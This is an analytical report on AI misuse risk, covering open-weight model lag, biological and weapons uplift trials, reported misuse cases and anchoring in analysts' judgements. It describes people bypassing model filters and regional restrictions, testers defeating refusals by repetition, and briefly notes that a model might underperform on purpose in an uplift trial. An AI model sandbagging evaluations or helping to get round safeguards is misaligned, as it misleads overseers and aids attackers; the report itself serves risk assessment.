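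It is unclear how urgent the danger is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US notices from 2 December. Three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be right if the danger is narrow for now, or if an attack would take resources that few have. Outsiders can't tell whether this is so without the names of the algorithms.

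The signs that defenders measure in attacks would not have revealed this ability. Account data would not have either, because an unreleased model has no customers. The first misuse might also be hard to recognise. Stuxnet's makers signed their software with stolen certificates, so if an attacker forged such a signature mathematically, investigators would probably assume at first that somebody had stolen the key. Agencies that know the details could tell incident responders which kinds of unexplained key theft to investigate further, although this might reveal the weakness.

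The delay before others have the same ability is especially important here, because owners can't fix a mathematical weakness with an ordinary update. They have to replace the algorithm in every system that uses it. If the weakness affects the secrecy of messages, replacing the algorithm won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The companies pointed out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

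### Estimating the delay before attackers catch up

An attacker can get hold of a strong model in several ways, and each has its own delay.

| Way of getting the ability | Delay after a closed model has it | What the model's developer can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | None after public release, within the limits of the safeguards | Requests, refusals and often results |
| Stolen or resold access | Little or none after release | The same, but under someone else's name |
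| Downloadable model of similar strength | 4 to 7 months in AISI's 2026 tests | Nothing, if attackers run it privately |
| Stolen copy of the model | None, and possibly before release | Nothing |

Stolen access is already common enough to matter, as the cases of the French-speaking activist and the ShinyHunters criminals show. A thief still faces the model's safeguards, so AISI's results with the safeguards off overstate what most stolen accounts would provide. But Anthropic, which blocks certain requests on its strongest models, lets verified security professionals do work that could serve either attack or defence. A thief who took over a verified account might get much closer to the ability AISI measured, with no delay.

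For open-weight (downloadable) models, the estimate starts with the time between a closed model first achieving a specific result and an open-weight model matching it on the same test. AISI made this comparison for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. In 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

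If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one should be able to solve Zero Energy between March and June 2027, counting from AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The later end of that range is more likely because open-weight models lagged further behind in long attacks than in short tasks. The estimate could still be wrong by months, because AISI measured the gap before any open-weight model had matched the jump Claude Mythos Preview made in April. AISI also warned that the figures do not predict whether later open-weight models will match it.

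In a more recent example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

Filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. If the next version improves by even half as much, filtering will have delayed this ability by less than one release. Anyone who downloads the model could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

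To calculate a delay from Moonshot's scores, an analyst also needs the date on which a closed model first reached about 81 percent on the same test. If that had happened in May 2026, for instance, the delay would be about six months, because Moonshot made its model available for download on 4 November. Comparing 81 percent on this test with a result on The Last Ones would be meaningless. Moonshot's scores also show that an open-weight model's score can more than double in one release, so an analyst who expects the gap with closed models to close gradually may be surprised.

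Price affects how many attackers will use a model once it is available. A full-length run on AISI's ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, though DeepSeek got less far. A run with Claude Opus cost $85, enough for 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 51 percent. Each failed attempt would also give an alert victim a chance to notice the attack.

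The open-weight gap is of little use for estimating how soon abilities that exist only in unreleased models, such as the one behind the cryptographic findings, will spread. That depends on when another laboratory builds something similar or somebody steals the model. After the release of Claude Mythos Preview, RUSI argued that the model belonged to a class of systems likely to spread, citing a similar OpenAI model and progress reported by China's 360 Digital Security Group. A company that restricts its own model gives defenders some time, but it can't know how much.

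### What developers stop seeing

When attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer may lose the best evidence of their skill, such as a user needing three explanations of a simple error message. The developer also can't close the account or warn the victim. AISI notes that refusals built into a downloadable model are often easy to remove. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts.

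When dangerous attackers leave a service, the remaining accounts can make misuse look less dangerous than it is. Suppose 50 dangerous attackers and 50 less dangerous ones misuse a developer's model. If 30 of the dangerous ones switch to a private model, the dangerous share of the developer's misusers falls from 50 percent to 29 percent, or 20 of the remaining 70. The developer's published figures will show an improvement even though the 30 who left are still active where it can't see them. A developer that reports a falling share should therefore also say whether known groups have left its service and whether investigators have found them using other models.

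Attackers who move to open-weight models can still leave evidence. If they rent the model from a hosting company, the company can find records of their activity, provided it keeps and checks them. Other attackers make mistakes, as the operators of the ARTEX server did by leaving it exposed.

Testing without safeguards is a better measure of what attackers can use when the model is open-weight, because anyone can remove its safeguards and have roughly what the testers have. When AISI switches off a closed model's safeguards, it measures capabilities that most attackers can't use. Independent testers can also test an open-weight model on the day of release without the developer's permission.

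## Signs where attacks are rare: biological and conventional weapons

Biological attacks are too rare to compare from year to year, as security firms do with break-ins. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of plots by people outside governments. It contains 89 biological plots in which somebody apparently meant to release an agent, and an agent was released in 23 of them. Four plots caused ten or more casualties, and none caused as many as 100.

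These attacks are so rare that even a large increase in danger might not show up for years. Suppose AI has raised the average rate of catastrophic attacks from one every 50 years to one every 10. The chance of five years without an attack would fall only from about 90 percent to about 61 percent. Five years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the rate had not changed, and the first attack could kill a great many people.

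Preparations are hard to count too, because a laboratory developing a vaccine does much of the same work as one developing a weapon. Analysts therefore have to rely on controlled trials, comparisons with experts and attempts at misuse. Most of the trials test whether AI widens access to known weapons.

### Trials that end with a written plan

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published an early trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 percent of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the trial is now only of historical interest.

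Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial with an unreleased model. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a search engine, some had the model, and others wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

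By that standard, the model improved the radiological plans but not the biological ones. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and in a second test the improvement no longer met the standard.

The biological result is moderately reassuring, although such a strict rule can miss a smaller benefit. The experts also disagreed widely. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorist operations gave them 19.6 percent. The study used the lower figure, which fell below its 4 percent threshold, but the average of the two, about 11 percent, would have been well above it. The disagreement does not affect the comparison with the control group, but it shows how uncertain experts are about plans that nobody can test.

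A newer trial used a different baseline, an existing AI model. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports giving novices five hours to write a plan using either its own Beam model or the baseline, Kimi K3. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would not have shown whether AI helps at all, because both groups used it.

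Novices gain more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people, 47 of whom had a scientific or technical background but little biology. Gupta and colleagues list the result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent, so the novices still got most answers wrong.

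### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received no training except in safety rules and, before the trial, in how to use language models.

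Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

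METR (2026), which tests AI models, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had made predictions. They had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would complete the core tasks. Some lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

One explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded.

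The people who avoided the models' mistakes may also have been the most able, so 41 percent is probably too high for the rest. Still, the figure suggests that better advice would have helped. The 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices could do with the newer models.

### What a null result can exclude

The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few successes their trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase, compared with 73 percent for a rise to about 17 percent.

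The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. Its results for the core tasks are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6, but a tenfold increase would almost certainly have been visible. Anyone who expected 2025 models to turn most novices into competent laboratory workers should have changed their mind.

No trial of this size can measure rare successes, which may be the ones that matter most. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could complete a dangerous project without AI and five in 1,000 could complete it with AI. The risk from novices would be five times as high, but there would still be a 68 percent chance that nobody in a group of 77 using AI would succeed.

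Trial conditions are also easier than real ones in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker might practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks and learn to use the models better than the participants did. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also warns that a model may perform worse than it could if it recognises an uplift trial.

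### Can AI replace an expert?

Possible attackers include organised groups and states as well as novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone attacker mainly gets information and help with problems from AI, while an organised group can combine that help with its members' skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they can already do so much, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

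In September 2026 Anthropic published an exercise that comes closer to testing whether AI can replace specialists. Five teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours and help from Claude Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists instead. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

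This is weak evidence that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least in planning. There were only five teams, and although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, no team tried it without it.

In a separate exercise, biology experts gave the same model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The model produced few new ideas and made mistakes that only knowledgeable users tended to catch. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the few specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

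*Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier trial, shows how better plans can still fail. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent. But participants who used that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker whose plan has four critical failures is not much closer to success than one whose plan has six, unless they can find and correct them.

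Anthropic was less reassuring about well-equipped groups, writing in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with its judgement about specialists, because a model can greatly speed up a capable team without replacing its best people.

### Five biology cases

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using its models for work that could support biological weapons. It withheld their names, countries and institutions, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In all five cases, the scientists had bypassed the company's regional restrictions.

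The first case began with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, which had come through a reseller's platform. The platform's developers later routed sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which helped mostly with clerical work.

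In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, for a state-linked laboratory. The research concerned how certain viruses evade the immune system, and its stated purpose was to weaken those viruses. The fourth and fifth researchers used Claude for computer-based work on venoms and toxins, both with largely medical aims. The fifth, who worked for a national programme, told Claude to describe the substances only vaguely in progress reports.

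Claude saved time in the first two cases. The researchers already had expertise and institutional support, and the help Anthropic describes was mostly editing, analysis and planning. Claude probably saved time in the third case too, since a laboratory equipped for such work presumably has people who can design experiments. But if the customer relied on Claude for the hypothesis because nobody there could have formed one, Claude did work that would otherwise have required a specialist. The fourth and fifth cases are unclear because Anthropic does not say whether the researchers or their colleagues could have done the computing themselves.

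None of the five cases shows that somebody was building a weapon. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the first project into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Even the scientists' intentions might not show whether a project is part of a weapons programme, since most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

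Making such judgements alone is also uncomfortable for a company. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun objected that AI companies have to make value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight.

Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for current models. The assurance did not cover novices, and Anthropic's *System card* (2025) says the company could not rule out at the time that Opus 4 would give dangerous help to less expert users. The assurance also does not cover the third case, because Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons.

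### Six conventional-weapons cases

The same misuse report describes six cases involving conventional weapons. In the four cases of weapons development, Anthropic found that the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. They mainly used Claude to write software and documents.

| Case | What Claude did | How far the work got | Missing specialists or saved time? |
|---|---|---|---|
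| Rocket and missile cell, Yemen | Wrote guidance software | One test firing, which appears to have failed | Probably missing software engineers |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages | Design and proposal | Saved time |
| Attack-drone swarm, Russia | Wrote and tested control software | Simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards | Unresolved |
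| Targeting software against air defences, China | Built about 16 modules | Twelve versions of the software | Saved time |
| Buying restricted goods, Russia | Found intermediaries and wrote tender documents | Orders and enquiries | Saved time |
| Intelligence on energy weapons, China | Gathered public information and drafted briefings | Reports for senior officials | Saved time |

The Yemeni cell is the best candidate for an example of wider access. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. Anthropic reports that the cell used Claude "in place of human software engineers", with one copy of the model writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. If the cell had no software engineers and could not have hired any, AI did work that the cell had no one to do.

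The cell had not yet achieved a result that would count as a new capability. Within hours of the test firing, its members went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong, and Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. The failure may have had nothing to do with the software. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that work without Claude, so it may have kept some of what it gained.

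The Russian drone developers are harder to judge. They were a small freelance team that designed drones to choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. That work would normally take people with several specialities. But the team also did ordinary freelance work through eight of its nine accounts and seems to have had ties to a university, so it may have had more of those skills than its size suggests.

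The other four users probably had, or could have hired, people to do the work. The Chinese air-defence researcher, for example, had links to military research institutions, and the Russian buyer automated the work of a procurement clerk. Saving that labour can still matter in a war if it brings a weapon into service a year earlier.

### Signs that could come before an attack

The most informative sign from a trial would be that novices with AI complete a whole sequence of laboratory work much more often than novices without it. Hong and colleagues' trial provides a baseline of about 6 percent for one such sequence. METR gives a 15-percentage-point gain as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret. Gains in test scores or in the quality of written plans would be weaker evidence, because wrong advice may not be apparent until someone tries to follow it.

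Evidence on whether AI helps people recover from failure would be especially useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring this separately from finding information, planning, solving problems and physical work. In the laboratory trial, novices often acted on bad advice, and in Anthropic's exercises the model's mistakes tended to go uncorrected when users did not know how to challenge it. If non-specialists began using the model to find and correct such mistakes, one of the main remaining obstacles would be disappearing.

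AI developers can look for the same thing in account data. If the Yemeni cell had carried out a successful second test after Claude explained the first failure, that would have been much stronger evidence than any amount of additional code. In biology, it would be worrying if a group with no relevant specialist stopped asking for help with documents and started reporting results from its own experiments, especially if it got past a problem that had held it up for months.

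The number of suspicious projects is much less informative. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. As with banned accounts, a higher number next year could reflect wider use of AI or better detection.

Tests of the models themselves can give the earliest warning. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology test questions are no longer informative about new models, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, which could open the work to more people and let experts try far more designs. Neither finding shows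 that anyone could make the result in a laboratory, but both are good reasons to run the next trial soon.

Trials with expert teams would fill the largest gap, since the laboratory trial tested only novices. They are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. Trials are also slow compared with model releases. Four new leading models came out during the 2025 laboratory trial, and its results appeared only the following February. METR therefore suggests running a large trial about every six months, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release.

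## Updating the verdict without anchoring on "only productivity"

If testers ran a large trial every six months, as METR suggests, somebody would have to revise a verdict on AI misuse twice a year. When new evidence arrives, people tend to adjust too little from their earlier judgement, which psychologists call anchoring. Here the earlier judgement is that AI brings attackers "only productivity", meaning only efficiency gains.

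### Why first judgements last

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. Participants then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Offering money for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

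People also anchor on their own unfinished work. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers, then adjusted upwards by far too little.

Anchoring does more damage when the world is changing. Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010), in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, point out that people give too much weight to the first few reports they receive, although those reports are the most likely to be out of date. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes an experiment in which people watched blurred pictures of everyday things come slowly into focus. Those who started with the blurriest version needed a clearer picture to recognise the object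 than those who started with a sharper one. Someone who has followed AI misuse since early 2024 may similarly need stronger evidence of a change than a colleague who started last month.

Intelligence agencies have studied such failures for decades under the name of strategic warning, the subject of Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise*. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war surprised American analysts, an official review found that they had often compared each day's reports hastily with the previous day's and had not considered the accumulated evidence as a whole. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* describes how several government agencies each held part of the evidence in 1941, and how some of it was lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese move south or into Siberia. Evidence on AI misuse is similarly scattered among developers, security firms and agencies.

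### How the verdict could outlast the evidence

Quarterly reviews can miss a large change that happens in small steps, as can tests that compare each model only with its predecessor. For example, four reviews in a row could accurately report a modest improvement while a gang that could never recruit an intrusion specialist gradually stops needing one.

Analysts can also raise the standard for "novel" over time. An analyst might have said in 2024 that a zero-day exploit developed with AI would be decisive. When Google reported one in May 2026, the analyst could reply that it needed a valid login and that the criminals might have been able to buy something similar. Both objections are sound, but almost any single case is open to a sound objection, so someone who looks for objections only after the event can keep the old verdict indefinitely. It is fairer to write down beforehand what would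 count as novel, and to examine evidence for "only productivity" just as sceptically.

Finally, reports can seem to confirm each other when they share a source or a blind spot. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people feel more confident when several pieces of information agree, even if they agree only because they overlap. A news story that repeats a company's verdict adds no evidence for it. Two security firms that examine different break-ins do add evidence, but less than it seems, because both mostly see the victim's side. If an attacker used AI on a private machine and left no trace of it, both firms would miss it.

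Anchoring also distorts judgements about many attackers at once. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 percent were red. The chance was 52 percent, but most people preferred a bet with a 50 percent chance, presumably because their estimates stayed too close to the 10 percent. Suppose each of 30 criminal groups has a 5 percent chance of gaining a new capability this year. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79 percent. It would be lower if they tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they use the same models. An analyst who considers the groups one at a time and rates each "unlikely" to succeed could easily write that it is "unlikely" that any of them will.

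### The case that "only productivity" was right when written

A verdict that was correct when made can later become wrong. The models analysts judged in 2024 and early 2025 were weak by today's standards, and no model finished even AISI's older simulated network until April 2026. People who wrote in 2024 that they had "not yet observed" new techniques were claiming only that they had seen none by then, which was probably true.

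Evidence from real break-ins also supported them. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) summarises several reports from that year. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found criminals using AI for phishing, voice cloning and collecting data on targets. Verizon found ransomware in 44 percent of confirmed breaches, and attackers had mostly got in through stolen credentials and software flaws. Incident data from Mandiant and the security firm Sophos likewise pointed to stolen access and weak logins. A gang that can break in with a bought password does not need a model that finds software flaws.

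Scepticism had a good record too. DARPA's 2016 contest between flaw-finding machines looked like a turning point, but little followed. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that hindsight makes people overrate how well they would have judged the same ambiguous evidence, so critics who know how events turned out should be modest.

The "only productivity" verdict is easy to defend for early 2025 but harder to defend for that autumn, because by then Anthropic had reported agents taking part in attacks. Reports based on break-ins also could not rule out that AI had widened access to attack capabilities. Even in 2026, several of the best-documented operations look like efficiency gains, so the verdict still fits many attackers. It would be a mistake to repeat it without its date or apply it to attackers it was not based on.

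### The opposite error

On 10 April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues said in a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, that AI was driving 80 percent of ransomware attacks. Two of them worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells AI-driven software for assessing cyber risk. The team counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

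The paper lists eight such groups, and their attacks total exactly 2,272. The team therefore counted every attack by any group it considered AI-enabled, whether or not anyone had found AI in that attack. By this method, if one LockBit member had once used a chatbot to edit an email, all 815 of the gang's attacks would count.

The labels had little support. For four groups that together accounted for 1,707 attacks, the paper cited advisories from the US agency CISA, but according to Gooding none of those advisories mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, it cited a web page that predicted AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covered. Without those five groups the share falls from 81 percent to 9 percent, and even that figure would measure only which groups used AI, not what AI added. The paper also called WannaCry and NotPetya examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date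 from 2017 and spread with an exploit that people had written.

Other publications then repeated the figure with more certainty. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan told members in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that the research had been "able to determine" that AI now powered 80 percent of ransomware attacks. In September, Sivesind assured readers in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that the statistic was not theoretical and came from real-world data. Rosenquist wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) that criminals had adopted AI faster than predicted. These three publications and the original amount to a single piece of bad evidence.

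TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that in late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its method. MIT took the paper offline by 31 October. Siegel replied that its main points were that attackers' use of AI was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but they do not depend on the 80 percent figure. MIT Sloan's own article on the subject, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now carries a note saying that editors removed references to the paper while its authors update it.

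The withdrawal is not evidence for "only productivity" either. Readers should go back to what they believed before they saw the worthless figure, but that is hard to do. Heuer describes an experiment in which people received invented feedback on how well they had done a task, and still believed they were good or bad at it after the experimenters told them the feedback was false. A reader who accepted the 80 percent figure in April might likewise have still assumed in November that AI was behind most ransomware, without remembering why.

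Detailed stories can produce the same exaggeration without any false statistics. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes a scenario that requires three events, each with a 70 percent chance. If the events are independent, the scenario has a 34 percent chance, but people tend to average the three figures and estimate 70 percent. An account in which AI finds a flaw, enters a network, avoids the alarms and collects a ransom can seem likely because each step seems likely on its own.

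False alarms also do harm. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier false warnings of a Japanese attack had lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor. In the ransomware case, Beaumont argued that organisations should concentrate on stolen logins and missing multi-factor authentication, and the incident evidence supported this. But a company that waits for an indisputable warning may wait too long. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to show how dangerous waiting for certainty can be.

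### A worked update

An analyst can respond to a warning by changing a probability by an amount that matches the evidence, without dismissing the warning or announcing a new era. Heuer's chapter uses an example from the Vietnam War to show why the starting probability matters. A pilot who identifies fighters correctly 80 percent of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter, in an area where 85 percent of the fighters are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would recognise 12 of the 15 Cambodian aircraft and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 reports of a Cambodian fighter would be right, so the probability that the attacker was Cambodian is 41 percent, not 80.

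The strength of such a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The pilot says "Cambodian" 80 percent of the time when that is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, so the ratio is 4. It is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

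Suppose an analyst wants to know whether small extortion gangs can now find zero-days themselves. The evidence and figures below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting judgement | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A security firm reports small gangs using zero-days that nobody was selling | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| An AI developer independently finds gang members who failed to find flaws alone and succeeded with its model | 3 | 18 to 9 | 67% |
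| A newspaper retells the security firm's report | 1 | 18 to 9 | 67% |

The newspaper story has a ratio of 1 because the newspaper would have run it whether or not the firm was right. An analyst who mistook it for a second discovery and multiplied by 6 again would reach 92 percent. The developer's finding counts separately because it rests on different records and the firm's report did not prompt the search. If it had, the developer might have interpreted ambiguous accounts to fit the report, and the finding's ratio should be lower than 3.

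The ratio of 6 for the security firm could come from dividing 30 percent by 5 percent. Perhaps the firm would notice and report such gangs 30 percent of the time if they existed, and would report them by mistake 5 percent of the time if they did not, for instance because it had missed a secret sale.

Those two percentages also imply that such a firm's silence is weak evidence that the gangs lack the ability. Suppose the analyst has reached 40 percent and then hears that a second firm, just as observant as the first, has seen nothing. In 100 such cases, the gangs would have the ability in 40, and the second firm would miss it in 28 of them. The gangs would lack it in the other 60, and the firm would correctly stay silent in 57. The firm would therefore be silent in 85 cases, and the gangs would have the ability in 28 of those, so its silence lowers the probability from 40 to about 33 percent.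 The first firm's report had raised it from 10 to 40 percent, and it would take about six independent silences to cancel that increase. If the second firm would have noticed the ability 90 percent of the time, its silence would have lowered the probability to about 7 percent.

Heuer uses India's 1998 nuclear tests to show how an absence of evidence can mislead. American intelligence had reported no sign of a coming test, but a country hiding its preparations would have shown few signs.

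By the same arithmetic, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a probability of 10 percent only to about 14 percent, which hardly seems worth a new verdict. Eight independent findings of that strength raise it to 74 percent, but an analyst who dismisses each one and returns to 10 percent will miss the whole increase.

The analyst can also remove evidence from the estimate. If the security firm withdrew its report, the analyst would divide the odds by 6, and the probability would fall from 67 to 25 percent. This requires a written list of what moved the estimate and by how much, since the analyst is unlikely to remember.

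Invented ratios can make guesses look more precise than they are. If the first ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10, the analyst should report a final probability of 40 to 77 percent. The starting figure also matters. On the same evidence, someone who started at 2 percent would end at 27 percent, and someone who started at 30 percent would end at 89 percent. The calculation can't settle their disagreement, but it shows that they disagree about the starting figure, not about the security firm.

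### Habits that keep a verdict open to change

According to Heuer, knowing about anchoring does not seem to be enough to prevent it, so analysts need procedures. The simplest is to fix a baseline date, such as October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and write it at the top of every review, with a reminder to allow for later improvements in ordinary tools. Once or twice a year, someone new to the question can read all the evidence since that date without seeing the current verdict. Heuer acknowledges that no experiment has shown that starting from scratch removes anchoring, but thinks it is worth trying.

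Analysts should also write down in advance what would change their minds. The analyst in the example might write that the estimate will rise if two unrelated gangs with well-documented pasts each use a zero-day that nobody was selling, and that it will fall if the AI developer's records show that the gang members had already been finding such flaws by themselves. Including a condition in each direction protects against both errors. Heuer recommends such lists partly because they make it harder to explain away an awkward development afterwards.

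For difficult cases Heuer developed an eight-step method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, lists the evidence, and compares each piece of evidence with all the explanations in a table. Evidence that fits every explanation drops out. The analyst then tries to disprove explanations instead of confirming a favourite, checks how far the conclusion depends on one or two items, reports the probability of every explanation, and lists future events that would change the result. The table for the extortion gangs might begin like this:

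| Evidence | The gangs only work faster | The gangs can now find zero-days | Investigators only detect more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More criminal tools with traces of AI authorship | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Unskilled gangs use zero-days that nobody was selling | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits only if they did so before AI |
| Old case files show that the same gangs always waited for public exploit code | Fits | Fits | Hard to explain if they now use zero-days |

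The traces of AI authorship don't affect the verdict, however many tools carry them. Together with the zero-days, the old case files count against better detection as an explanation, because they show that the gangs' behaviour has changed, though the files look useless by themselves. The method can still fail if nobody thinks of the right explanation. For example, this table omits the possibility that a new broker is quietly supplying all the gangs.

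Finally, analysts can make forecasts and score them. For example, an analyst can give a probability that, before 30 June 2027, at least two named security firms will report a zero-day by a gang with no earlier record of one. "Attackers will gain new capabilities" is too vague to score. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 67 percent scores 0.11 if the event happens and 0.45 if it does not.

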